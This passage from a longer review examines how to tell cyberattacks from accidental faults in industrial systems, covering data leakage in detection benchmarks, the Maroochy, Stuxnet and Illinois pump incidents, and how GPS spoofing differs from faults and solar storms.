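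That creates data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the classifier during training. Each file keeps only some of the rows from a recording, in their original order, and neighbouring rows are often almost identical. If one row is in the training set and its neighbour is in the test set, the classifier can get the second right by memorising the first. Islam and Shihavuddin measured the effect by training the same kind of classifier on data split in different ways. The task was to separate attacks from all other events, so guessing would score 0.50.

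| How the data were divided | Test rows with a near-copy in training | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows from the pooled files | 45.8% | 0.905 |
| Random rows inside each file (the original 2014 rule) | 46.0% | 0.906 |
| Whole files held out | 5.0% | 0.594 |

Holding out whole files for testing removed most of the near-copies, and the classifier lost most of its apparent skill. It then labelled most natural events as attacks. Retuning it for the new split recovered less than 0.01, so poor settings do not explain the drop.

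The 0.594 is not directly comparable with the 0.44 in ActiGrid, because ActiGrid separates five causes instead of two. The 0.44 is the larger improvement over guessing. The leak explains why the older scores were so high, but not why classifiers do so badly on new files, so the caution of Rashid and colleagues about the remaining difficulty still applies.

The advantage from a nearby training row fades over about two and a half rows, so keeping test rows a few places away from every training row would remove most of the leak. Researchers still split data in ways that could allow it. *PTMTD* (2026) turns the MSU/ORNL data into 78,357 overlapping windows of 20 rows and uses 80% of the windows for training. Adjacent windows share 19 of their 20 rows, so a random split would put nearly identical windows on both sides. Splitting the data in time order would largely avoid this.

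Other datasets have similar problems. In *AquaSense-ICS* (2026), a random forest for water-quality monitoring scores a macro-F1 of 0.976 when readings are split at random between training and testing, but 0.341 when it is trained on earlier readings and tested on later ones. The sensors report every one or two seconds, so with a random split, almost every test reading was taken within seconds of a training reading. Conditions that changed over time could also explain part of the drop, but a classifier in a real plant would face those too.

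Leakage also makes some older results on attribution hard to interpret. *Data-Driven Approach for Detection of Physical Faults and Cyber Attacks* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) simulated faults in electric motors and attacks designed to imitate them. Its system separated attacks, faults and normal operation with 95.5% accuracy. But the 12,800 samples came from only 128 scenarios, an average of 100 each, and the researchers picked 80% of the samples at random for training. Almost every test sample therefore came from a scenario also used in training. The test shows that the imitations left traces in the electric current, but not that the system would recognise a new fault or attack.

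A classifier can also score well by using information that has nothing to do with how an attack works. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins examined a separate medical dataset, WUSTL-EHMS-2020, which combines network traffic with patients' vital signs. A random forest achieved a perfect macro-F1 of 1.00. When the researchers removed identifiers such as device addresses, along with some connection flags, its macro-F1 fell to 0.81 and it found only 49% of the attacks. The addresses had largely revealed which computer was attacking, and an attacker could use a different one.

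The best protection against memorisation is to hold out a whole file, patient, scenario or site for testing. Ugwuabonyi and Perkins kept each heart recording entirely within the training or test data, although the same patient may appear in several recordings. Aljumaily and colleagues tested on new episodes and then on a new site, where performance collapsed. Even a test without near-copies of the training data can therefore be a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

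### Attack rates and labels chosen by the researchers

Even without leakage, a test score depends on the proportion of attacks the researchers include. Attacks make up 23% of the oilfield episodes and nearly 90% of the windows in the main medical test of attribution. They make up 71% of the MSU/ORNL samples, and *Detecting Cyberattacks in Industrial Control Systems Using Online Learning Algorithms* (2019) notes that the testbed's creators set this proportion.

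Such rates make a classifier's attack labels look far more reliable than they would be at a real site. The earlier example of priors had one attack for every 200 accidental disagreements. If a classifier labelled 16% of those accidents as attacks, as happened with fault windows in the oilfield, it would make 32 false accusations for each correct one, even if it recognised every attack. Multiplying its probabilities by realistic priors would prevent many of the false accusations, but it would also miss many real attacks.

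The researchers also wrote or staged all the attacks, and they mostly tested their classifiers on the same kinds of attack used in training. The oilfield attacks by an attacker who knew the process model come closest to a test on an unfamiliar attack, and almost none of them were labelled correctly.

Finally, the researchers decided how closely attacks resemble faults. The medical benchmark, like the oilfield simulator and the MSU/ORNL data, includes attacks that imitate faults, so some of the confusion between causes comes from the design. The tests are still fair, because a sensible attacker would imitate a fault too. But the same classifier would score higher against cruder attacks and lower against attacks that imitated every detail of a fault. The error rates of 16% for oilfield fault windows and 40% for medical ones therefore cannot be applied to another plant or hospital, because nobody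 knows how often real attackers imitate faults.

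## What have real incidents shown?

Operators in a real incident start without knowing the cause, unlike researchers testing a classifier, who staged or labelled every test case. Operators' first explanation may mistake an attack for a failure, or a failure for an attack. Investigators eventually established the cause, or at least ruled one out, in three well-known industrial cases.

| Incident | First explanation | What settled it | Time taken |
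|---|---|---|---|
| Maroochy sewerage system, Australia, 2000 | Faulty installation | Radio logs and a renumbered pumping station | About seven weeks |
| Stuxnet, Iran, discovered in 2010 | No public account from the operators | Analysis of the malicious code | Months, perhaps years |
| Water pump in Illinois, 2011 | Intrusion from Russia | Plant logs and a contractor's explanation | 15 days |

### The Maroochy sewage attack

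Maroochy Shire, in Queensland, had 142 sewage pumping stations that exchanged alarms and commands with a central computer by radio. A contractor, Hunter Watertech, had recently installed the control system. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022) dates the first unusual faults to late January 2000. The system had never recorded more than three or four faults a day, but the number now rose sharply. Pumps failed to run when they should have, alarms did not reach the central computer, and the computer lost contact with some stations.

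In Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, the utility's operations coordinator recalled that staff first blamed a neighbouring control system or poorly implemented software. This was a reasonable guess for a new installation, and nobody was yet recording the radio messages that could have shown it was wrong.

Hunter Watertech reinstalled the software and checked the system, but the faults continued. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, report that the engineer in charge believed the pump settings kept changing in ways the system could not have produced automatically. Reinstalling the software was a useful test because it should have fixed a software fault. It did not prove an attack, since defective hardware or a wrong setting elsewhere could also have caused the continuing faults.

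Yager, an investigator at Hunter Watertech, ran the better test. He began logging all the radio traffic, and the messages corrupting the system seemed to come from pumping station 14. He visited the station and found it working properly, with no signs of tampering. He then changed its identification number from 14 to 3, so any later message from "station 14" had to come from another device.

On 16 March, during another series of malfunctions, Yager's computer communicated with a false station 14. He blocked its messages for a while, but then briefly lost network access himself, and the intruder began to use number 1.

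Like the active tests described earlier, the renumbering made two causes produce different results. If station 14 had been faulty, it would have kept sending bad messages under its new number, 3. A forgotten device with a duplicate number could have kept sending messages as station 14, but it would have been very unlikely to change its number after somebody blocked it.

The attack continued after its cause was known. A pumping station overflowed ten days later, and in all the attack released about 800,000 litres of raw sewage. Police arrested Vitek Boden, a former site supervisor for Hunter Watertech, on 23 April, more than five weeks after the confrontation with the false station. They found a laptop, a radio and a stolen pumping-station computer in his car. Accounts of the arrest differ. Abrams and Weiss describe a chance traffic stop in one passage and police surveillance in another, while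 Computerwoche credits private investigators hired by the utility.

The intrusions ended with the arrest, but Idaho National Laboratory found that faults did not return to normal until October, six months later, because the problems had compounded. Anyone who assumed that an attack's effects end when the intrusions end would have misread the faults during that period.

#### The evidence in court

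Boden argued that malfunctions or mistakes by council staff could have caused some of the messages. He pointed to three identical sets of messages sent on the same day from addresses 000, 099 and 004. The prosecution blamed him only for the set from 004, and two engineers testified that the others came from people trying to repair the damage. Repair work had produced messages with the same content as the attack, so investigators needed the addresses and the circumstances to tell them apart.

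The case against Boden also rested on physical evidence. The computer in his car had the address 004, which the intruder had used earlier that evening to disable alarms at four stations. The laptop's startup and shutdown times were consistent with the attacks Yager had logged.

The Court of Appeal allowed Boden's appeal in part on 10 May 2002 and set aside six of his 30 convictions, according to the official record in Queensland Judgments. Abrams and Weiss wrongly list the appeal as rejected. The court considered, among other questions, whether the jury could have reached its verdicts on the evidence. Proving that someone carried out a series of attacks is easier than proving that he caused each event in the series.

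The utility also had a motive to claim an attack. According to Crawford, who wrote the Computerwoche article, the utility disclosed its suspicions because the environmental regulator was trying to prosecute it. Its word alone would therefore have been weak evidence, but the court could examine the radio log independently.

The Maroochy attack was only partly a sensor attack. Boden sent false data and suppressed alarms, but he also sent unauthorised commands and changed the stations' settings. An operator who looked only for false readings would have missed much of what he did.

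### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malicious software that interfered with the centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant at Natanz. The best-known technical analysis is *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013). Stuxnet attacked two different parts of the plant. The first attack interfered with the system that protected the centrifuges from excessive pressure, and the second, some years later, changed their speed.

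In the pressure attack, the malicious code ran inside the controller, between the sensors and the legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The legitimate program kept running on these false readings, so the control-room screens indicated normal operation and the alarm software received no abnormal readings.

Stuxnet used recorded normal readings to conceal an attack, but that doesn't mean the recordings hid all the damage. Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* describes a major problem in one section of the plant between November 2009 and late January 2010. It directly affected at least 11 cascades (groups of connected centrifuges). Analysts usually link that damage to Stuxnet's later attack on centrifuge speed, which was simpler and less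 well hidden.

The centrifuges also broke often without any attack. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency put ordinary failures at up to 10% a year. The affected section had 18 cascades, normally with 164 centrifuges each, or about 2,950 in all. At 10% a year, about 74 would fail in three months. If the number in the title is right and 1,000 failed in that time, that was more than 13 times as many.

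Independent wear would hardly explain such a rate, but an accident affecting many machines could, and the attackers seem to have relied on this ambiguity. Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013) gives an estimate that well over half the development cost went into hiding the attack, whose damage was disguised as a reliability problem. The estimate is an outsider's, and nobody has published the real budget.

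In a log with one reading a second, the 21-second loop would have shown up as the same noise repeating every 21 entries. Even a log with one reading a minute would have cycled through only seven values, because readings 60 seconds apart fall on the same seven points of the loop. A gauge connected separately from the controller would have been a better check. Authenticating the controller's messages would not have helped, because the controller was supplying the false values.

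No check of the readings at the Natanz plant is publicly known to have exposed the attack. An antivirus company in Belarus identified the software in June 2010, and analysts then worked out what it was designed to damage by studying its code, which gave them evidence that the plant's operators could not have obtained from the centrifuges alone.

### The Illinois water pump

The 2011 case began with a real failure when a pump burned out at the Curran-Gardner water district near Springfield, Illinois. On 8 November, a repairman checked the control system's logs and found a connection from a Russian internet address five months earlier. The username beside it belonged to Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the system.

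Two days later, the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center issued a report titled "Public Water District Cyber Intrusion". It alleged that an intruder from Russia had made the control system turn on and off until the pump burned out. Joe Weiss, who had co-written the Maroochy case study, obtained the report and wrote about it on his blog. News organisations then described the incident as possibly the first successful cyberattack on American infrastructure.

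*Comedy of Errors Led to False ‘Water-Pump Hack’ Report* (Zetter, 2011) explains that Mimlitz was on holiday in Russia in June when someone from the water district rang and asked him to check some data. He logged in from there without mentioning where he was. He told the Associated Press (2011) that a phone call to him would have cleared the matter up immediately.

ICS-CERT, the federal team that responds to cyber incidents in industrial control systems, learned of the allegation on 16 November and sent people to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect logs. A week later, its *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) reported that neither the team nor the FBI had found any evidence of an intrusion.

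That finding ruled out the published story but did not explain the pump's failure, which ICS-CERT was still investigating. Mimlitz told Zetter that the logs showed an electrical or mechanical fault and no sign that anyone had turned the control system on and off. He had an interest in clearing his name, but the federal investigators had examined the same logs and reached a conclusion consistent with his account.

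The log-in was weak evidence of an attack from the start. Suppose, with invented figures, that a search of several months of logs would find an unfamiliar foreign connection in 30% of attacks and 10% of ordinary failures. Finding one would then be three times as likely in an attack as in an ordinary failure. With prior odds of 1 to 200, it would raise the probability of an attack from 0.5% to only about 1.5%. The five-month gap weakens the evidence further, because an intruder who wanted to break the pump had little reason to wait.

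The original report also mentioned "glitches" in remote access during the two or three months before the failure. Mimlitz blamed an old computer and network changes that another contractor had made about a year earlier. The broken pump, unreliable connection and foreign log-in each had an ordinary explanation, but together they looked convincingly like an attack. Asking the person whose username was in the log could have tested that interpretation.

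According to RFE/RL, a Senate subcommittee later found that the intelligence centre and an office of the Department of Homeland Security kept circulating the claim after the FBI had judged it baseless. Because the repeated reports all came from one source, anyone who counted each as further evidence would have become more confident in a mistaken claim.

### Satellite navigation

Interference with satellite navigation is far more common than attacks like these. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals with radio noise, which normally leaves receivers with no position rather than a false one. Spoofing is a sensor attack because it imitates the signals and makes receivers calculate a false position.

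In June 2025, the International Air Transport Association and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency reported that GPS signal losses recorded in airlines' flight data had risen by 220% between 2021 and 2024. This figure alone does not show how many losses came from jamming, spoofing or an aircraft's own equipment.

Frequent interference in a region raises the prior probability that a GPS loss there is deliberate. If 100 aircraft lose GPS in one region on a day when equipment faults would normally account for two losses, deliberate interference is the likely cause of any one loss. The same loss in a region with little interference might well be a fault. The interference may also be aimed at drones rather than the airliners overhead, so a high probability of attack is little help in identifying the intended target.

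#### Why a false set of signals can agree

A satellite-navigation receiver measures how long each satellite's signal takes to arrive and multiplies the time by the speed of light. The result is a pseudorange, which is the distance to the satellite plus an error from the receiver's own clock:

pseudorange = distance + (speed of light × clock error) + noise

The receiver's clock error is the same for every satellite. The receiver must solve for three coordinates and the clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. A fifth lets it check for errors, because if one pseudorange is wrong, usually no position will fit all five. This check, known as receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), can detect one faulty satellite with five in view but usually needs six to identify it.

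A simplified version on a straight road shows how spoofing passes the check. Four radio beacons stand at −6, 0, 10 and 16 km, and the receiver is at 4 km. Its clock error adds 1 km to every range. The two western beacons are 6 km apart, as are the two eastern ones, so the ranges within each pair should differ by 6 km.

| Ranges in km | Beacon at −6 | Beacon at 0 | Beacon at 10 | Beacon at 16 | Result |
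|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct signals | 11 | 5 | 7 | 13 | Both pairs agree; position 4 km |
| One faulty beacon | 11 | 5 | 7 | 14 | Eastern pair disagrees |
| Spoofed signals | 13 | 7 | 5 | 11 | Both pairs agree; position 6 km |

The spoofer has calculated the ranges that a receiver at 6 km would measure. All four are wrong by 2 km, but they agree with each other as well as the correct ones would. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in power grids. The check can still help if the spoofer controls only some of the signals, because a mixture of true and false ranges will usually disagree.

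#### The clues that remain

Satellite signals are very weak after travelling about 20,000 km, so even a small transmitter can overpower them. When this happens, every satellite's signal may become stronger at once, and all may arrive at a similar strength, whereas the strength of real signals varies with each satellite's height above the horizon. But signals also get stronger when a vehicle leaves a forest, and a careful spoofer can match the power of the real ones.

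The receiver's clock provides another check. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond, so a spoofer whose timing is wrong by ten microseconds makes every range wrong by 3 km. The receiver calculates this shared error as an error in its own clock, so the position is unaffected but the clock appears to jump. If the clock normally drifts by less than a hundredth of a microsecond per second, a jump this large is very unusual.

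A time error can come from a fault in GPS itself rather than an attack. In January 2016, a mistake in the GPS ground system made a broadcast time correction wrong by about 13 microseconds and disrupted timing equipment in many countries. The wide spread of the error was evidence against spoofing, because one transmitter on the ground cannot reach receivers all over the world.

A sudden change in reported position can be equally revealing, since an airliner flying at 250 metres per second cannot move 50 km in one second. But a spoofer can begin with the true position and shift it by one metre per second, which causes no jump and still produces an error of 3.6 km after an hour. The reported position can also jump without spoofing, for instance when buildings reflect the signals or when the receiver regains them after a tunnel.

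Inertial sensors can catch slower changes because they measure a vehicle's own acceleration and rotation and need no outside signal, but their errors grow with time. If a cheap accelerometer has an uncorrected bias of 0.01 metres per second squared, the position calculated from it will be off by 18 metres after one minute and about 1.8 km after ten. If a spoofer shifts the GPS position by one metre per second, that position will be off by 60 metres after one minute and 600 metres after ten. The spoofing is therefore noticeable after one minute, but after ten the larger inertial error could hide it.

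Muniraj and Farhood applied this kind of comparison to a small drone in 2017 (*A Framework for Detection of Sensor Attacks on Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). They ran 3,264 simulations with different flight paths, wind directions and attacks. The false GPS positions were either a fixed 3 to 15 metres from the true ones or drifted away from them at 0.3 to 2.5 metres per second. A Kalman filter predicted the position from inertial sensors, a pressure altimeter and earlier GPS readings. The detectors, including CUSUM, then tested the residuals.

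Wind was the main innocent explanation, since it also pushes a drone off course. Muniraj and Farhood therefore looked for a quantity that wind hardly affects. They compared the drone's direction of travel, calculated without GPS, with the direction of its planned path. In an example with a steady wind of four metres per second and moderate turbulence, the two directions stayed within about five degrees. Under spoofing, they differed by much more, because the autopilot turned the drone to correct an error that did not exist.

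The detectors were later adjusted using real flights with simulated spoofing. The method works well for separating a false GPS position from wind, but it is less useful for telling an attack from a fault, because an accidental GPS error of 15 metres would make the autopilot turn in the same way. The filter also estimates the biases of the inertial sensors, so it might register slow spoofing as a change in one of those biases.

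The strongest clue to an attack is several receivers reporting the same false position. A simple spoofer sends all its imitation signals from one antenna, so they all reach a more distant receiver later by the same amount. That receiver treats the delay as clock error and calculates the same false position as a nearby one. In June 2017, for example, more than 20 ships in the Black Sea reported false positions, many of them at an airport.

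Separate faults would almost never make different ships report the same wrong position. A software error might, if it made every receiver of one model report a default location, so agreement between different models is better evidence of spoofing. This evidence is unavailable when a spoofer targets a single receiver or when nobody compares the positions.

#### How a solar storm differs

Solar storms can disturb many receivers at once without any attacker. In May 2024, the strongest storm in about two decades disrupted satellite guidance on farm machinery in North America during the planting season. Like the ice that blocked all three of Air France 447's speed probes, the storm was a single cause that affected separate pieces of equipment.

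A storm changes the density of electrons in the upper atmosphere, which delays the satellites' signals. The added length of a pseudorange, in metres, is:

delay = 40.3 × N / f²

N is the number of free electrons in a column with a cross-section of one square metre between the satellite and the receiver, and f is the signal's frequency in hertz. If N is 10¹⁸, the delay is about 16 metres on the main GPS frequency of 1,575 MHz and 27 metres on the second frequency of 1,228 MHz. The second delay is always about 1.65 times the first, so a receiver that uses both frequencies can measure most of the delay and remove it. Severe storms also make signals flicker, and a receiver that loses one frequency can no longer make this correction.

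| Clue | Spoofing from one antenna | Solar storm |
|---|---|---|
| Area affected | Within the transmitter's range, about 400 km for a high-flying aircraft and a transmitter on the ground | Often a continent or more |
| Positions reported | Many receivers share one false position | Errors differ between receivers |
| Signal strength | Often rises for all satellites together | Fluctuates separately for each satellite |
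| Difference between frequencies | Depends on how the spoofer generates the signals | Delays follow the fixed ratio |
| Outside records | Nearby receivers may show the same false position | Magnetic and solar instruments record the storm |

The pattern of reported positions is the best way to tell spoofing from a solar storm. A storm delays each satellite's signal by a different amount, because each crosses a different part of the atmosphere. The resulting errors are usually metres or tens of metres, and they don't make the reported positions converge on one place. Jamming is harder to tell from a storm, since both can leave a receiver with no position, so the area affected and the records of solar activity matter more.

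### Why these cases cannot give an error rate

Maroochy's staff mistook an attack for a fault, and the Illinois investigators made the opposite mistake. We can't estimate from the known incidents how often either mistake happens, because we don't know how many attacks went unrecognised or how many false suspicions went unreported.

Suppose 40 attacks take place and operators recognise ten of them but record the other 30 as faults. Public records would then contain only the ten, so recall would appear to be 100% when it was really 25%. False accusations are underreported too, since operators who suspect an intruder and then find a loose wire have little reason to announce it. The Illinois mistake is public because somebody leaked the report.

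The attacks that came to light also had features that made them easier to detect. Boden went out with his equipment at least 46 times, which gave Yager many chances to record him. If he had gone out only once, the utility might have gone on blaming the installation. Stuxnet spread to computers outside Natanz, where antivirus researchers could examine it. Spoofing is easier to notice when it makes a ship appear to be at an airport than when it shifts the ship's reported position by 200 metres.

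In all three industrial cases, the deciding evidence came from outside the process readings: a radio log, a piece of malicious code, and interviews and computer logs. This is a reason to collect such evidence, but the pattern may also reflect which cases become well known. When a physical check quickly exposes a false reading, the incident may end too soon for anyone to write about it.

A company could estimate its own miss rate by choosing closed fault reports at random and investigating them as thoroughly as Yager investigated station 14. The sample would have to include faults that looked ordinary, because a successfully disguised attack would look like one of them. Even then, the estimate would be a minimum, since investigators could still miss an attacker who had altered the records as well as the readings.
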